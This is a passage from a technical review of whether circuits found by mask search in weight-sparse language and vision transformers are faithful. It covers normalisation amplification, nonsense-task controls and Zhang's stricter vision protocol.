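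| Pruned model | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| Pruned model, intact model's length | 1 | 1 | 22.4 | 0.04 |

The pruned model has a tenth of the evidence but prefers the right word more strongly. A reader looking only at the pruned model would think that one node performs the task, when ten nodes share it in the full model.

To block this, Drori ran the intact model on each batch, recorded the lengths, and made the pruned model divide by the saved lengths. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

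Some of that increase does not show that the smaller circuits were wrong. Dividing by a different positive number at the last normalisation mainly changes the model's confidence, and usually not which word it ranks first. Normalisation earlier in the model can do more harm, because a signal that was too weak to activate a later neuron may become strong enough.

Freezing the lengths also had mixed effects on new prompts. It improved the IOI circuits' performance on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels. In the model with 1,024 channels it made them worse, which surprised Drori. He still thinks freezing is right in principle. But he notes that he tuned the search settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky setting could explain either result. Since one model improved and the other got worse, we can't say whether freezing makes circuits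 more faithful.

### A stricter protocol for vision models

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Siyu Zhang (2026) applied several of these lessons to a mask search for vision transformers. The main model, DeiT-III, has 74,160 nodes and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For each of 100 classes, the search looks for a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decision on whether an image belongs to that class. It replaces the activation of each discarded node with that node's average.

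The search trains on the model's own decisions, right or wrong, instead of the correct labels. It also limits amplification with a clamp. If $s$ is the scale that a normalisation layer computes in the pruned model and $s_{\text{clean}}$ its scale in the intact model on the same image, the pruned model divides by

$$\max(s_{\text{clean}},\, s)$$

A shrunken stream is therefore not scaled up. Zhang tried dividing by $s_{\text{clean}}$ alone, as Drori had, but the calculation sometimes overflowed because the averages made some activations far larger than in the intact model. Nine circuits then lost all their nodes. Allowing a scale larger than $s_{\text{clean}}$ avoids this.

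To compare models fairly, Siyu Zhang trimmed their circuits to the same fidelity, measured by Cohen's $\kappa$:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If the circuit and the model agree on 89% of images and would agree on 50% by chance, $\kappa$ is 0.78. Even at a lower average $\kappa$ of 0.69, a circuit in the dense model needs 15% of the nodes, or about 11,000. Two searches that presented the images in the same order found circuits of similar size, but the circuits' IoU was only 0.65. It would be about 0.08 for random sets of that size.

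#### Baselines and controls

The baseline shuffles each mask within each layer and node type, so the shuffled circuit has the same number of nodes of each type in each layer as the original. The trained circuits agree with their models on 89% to 90% of images, and the shuffled ones on at most 68%. Agreement therefore depends on which nodes the mask keeps, not just on how many or in which layers. But a nonsense circuit would also agree with the model more often than its shuffled copies, so this baseline can't show whether training the mask recovered a mechanism the model uses or assembled a new one.

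Zhang also ran a control closer to Drori's nonsense task, training masks on labels that assigned images of an unrelated class to the class in question, for example labelling every zebra a pizza. The masks produced the assigned label on 92.9% of new images with 19% of the dense model's nodes. When the labels were random, so that there was no rule to learn, accuracy on new images was 52.5%. As in the language model, the masks could connect a feature the model has to an output it doesn't normally affect. Training masks on the model's own decisions doesn't reward such connections, but the masks could still make them.

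Freezing the normalisation also lowered the label-trained masks' accuracy by 22.6 points in the dense model. This drop does not by itself prove that they relied on amplification, because masks trained with the clamp also get worse without it, with $\kappa$ falling from 0.78 to 0.63 in the dense model. Each mask fits the normalisation it was trained with, just as masks fit their training ablation. A drop after freezing would be proof only if masks trained under the stricter rule were less affected by such changes.

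The best evidence for Siyu Zhang's circuits comes from deleting 70% of the intact model's weights and then restoring some of them. Restoring deleted weights inside a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class, summed over the 100 classes. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes undid at most 42%. When the restored weights were exactly matched for layer and importance, those inside the circuit undid 94% of the damage and those outside undid 8%. Zhang never trained the masks on the damaged model, so this is an independent test. It suggests that a stricter search can find parts the model needs, but it doesn't show that each node keeps its role.

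### Which objections reach the original circuits

Drori chose zero ablation, so results that depend on it don't carry over to Gao and colleagues' circuits. A commenter on his post, who may be from the OpenAI team because they mention "our experiments" on the same comparison, reports that zero ablation generally gave larger circuits than mean ablation in those experiments. The two sets of models evidently respond differently to ablation.

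Uniform attention can arise under either method. If a mask discards all of a head's query and key channels and averages replace them, every token has the same query and key, so the head attends equally to all tokens unless something else distinguishes positions. The bracket circuit depends on such a head, and its uniform attention would be suspect without further evidence. The errors on long lists support it, because if the intact head attended only to brackets, its signal wouldn't be diluted as the list grew. In the string circuit, the mask kept the key used to find the opening quote, and the team checked the constant query in the intact model.

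The wrong rule in the IOI experiment is also less of a concern for these circuits. In the string task, the two prompts in a pair differ only in the opening quote, so no second cue predicts the answer. Other tasks may have more than one cue. In one, the model must infer from a file's name whether the code will read the file or write to it, and the masked model could use only some of the clues that the full model uses.

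The nonsense task also raises doubts about the search method. Like Drori, Gao and colleagues trained their masks on correct answers with a penalty on size, and the vision experiment shows that masks can also learn an invented rule when averages replace the removed values. That experiment used thousands of nodes where Drori's circuit needed about 30, so it doesn't show that tiny nonsense circuits exist in the OpenAI models. But small size and low loss are weak evidence for any of the 20 circuits Gao and colleagues found, only three of which were examined closely by hand.

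Amplification probably affects these circuits too. The models normalise the residual stream, and the researchers didn't freeze the normalisation scale. Replacing discarded activations with their averages preserves the constant part of each one, so the stream may shrink less than it would with zeros. But a channel that is equally often 2 and −2 averages 0, so it disappears either way. The scale the researchers fitted to the output scores can also strengthen a weak preference, even if the normalisation doesn't.

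These problems matter most for the claim that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller than dense ones. The claim compares the smallest circuits the search can find, and their size might reflect how easily each model's parts can be made to do a task rather than how the model does it. Siyu Zhang's results show that the extraction can bias such a comparison. With the clamp, circuits in vision models pruned to 90% sparsity were slightly larger than the dense model's, and without it they looked smaller, although neither difference was statistically clear in that comparison. These shifts were a few percent of the nodes at most, far too small to explain a 16-fold gap. Zhang's models were also pruned after ordinary training, whereas the OpenAI models were sparse for much of their training and could adapt to sparsity. The gap is probably real in some form, but as Drori points out, it should be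 measured again with a search that produces faithful circuits.

### Later work

The abstract of the 2026 version, published at the machine learning conference ICML, repeats the original claims, including that the study validates its circuits "with considerable rigor", and doesn't mention the replication. The claim of rigor is fair for the string and bracket circuits but less convincing for the others, which are supported by low loss and the removal test, without a comparable analysis of what each node does.

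One commenter on Drori's post accepts the role changes, calls their demonstration "very crisp", and asks what would happen in models trained without normalisation. Another recommends adversarially ablating the discarded nodes, which would also make freezing the scales unnecessary.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examine when a single weight matters across the whole training distribution, without using task masks. A language model writes a short description of those cases, which they then test on new data. According to the conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, 17% to 35% of nonzero weights in two sparse models passed this test, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones. This result supports the idea that sparse training makes a model's parts easier to understand,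 and no mask search could have produced it. It doesn't show that the circuits are correct, because a task mask can misrepresent a weight's role even when that role is clear.

Gao and colleagues released their sparse models and the pruned circuits, so other researchers can apply Drori's tests to the originals. The quickest test would be to compare the activations of every kept node in the pruned and intact models on the same prompts. Testing nonsense versions of the 20 tasks would take longer, because the team tuned the search with 256 pruning runs for each model and task, and a fair control would need the same tuning.
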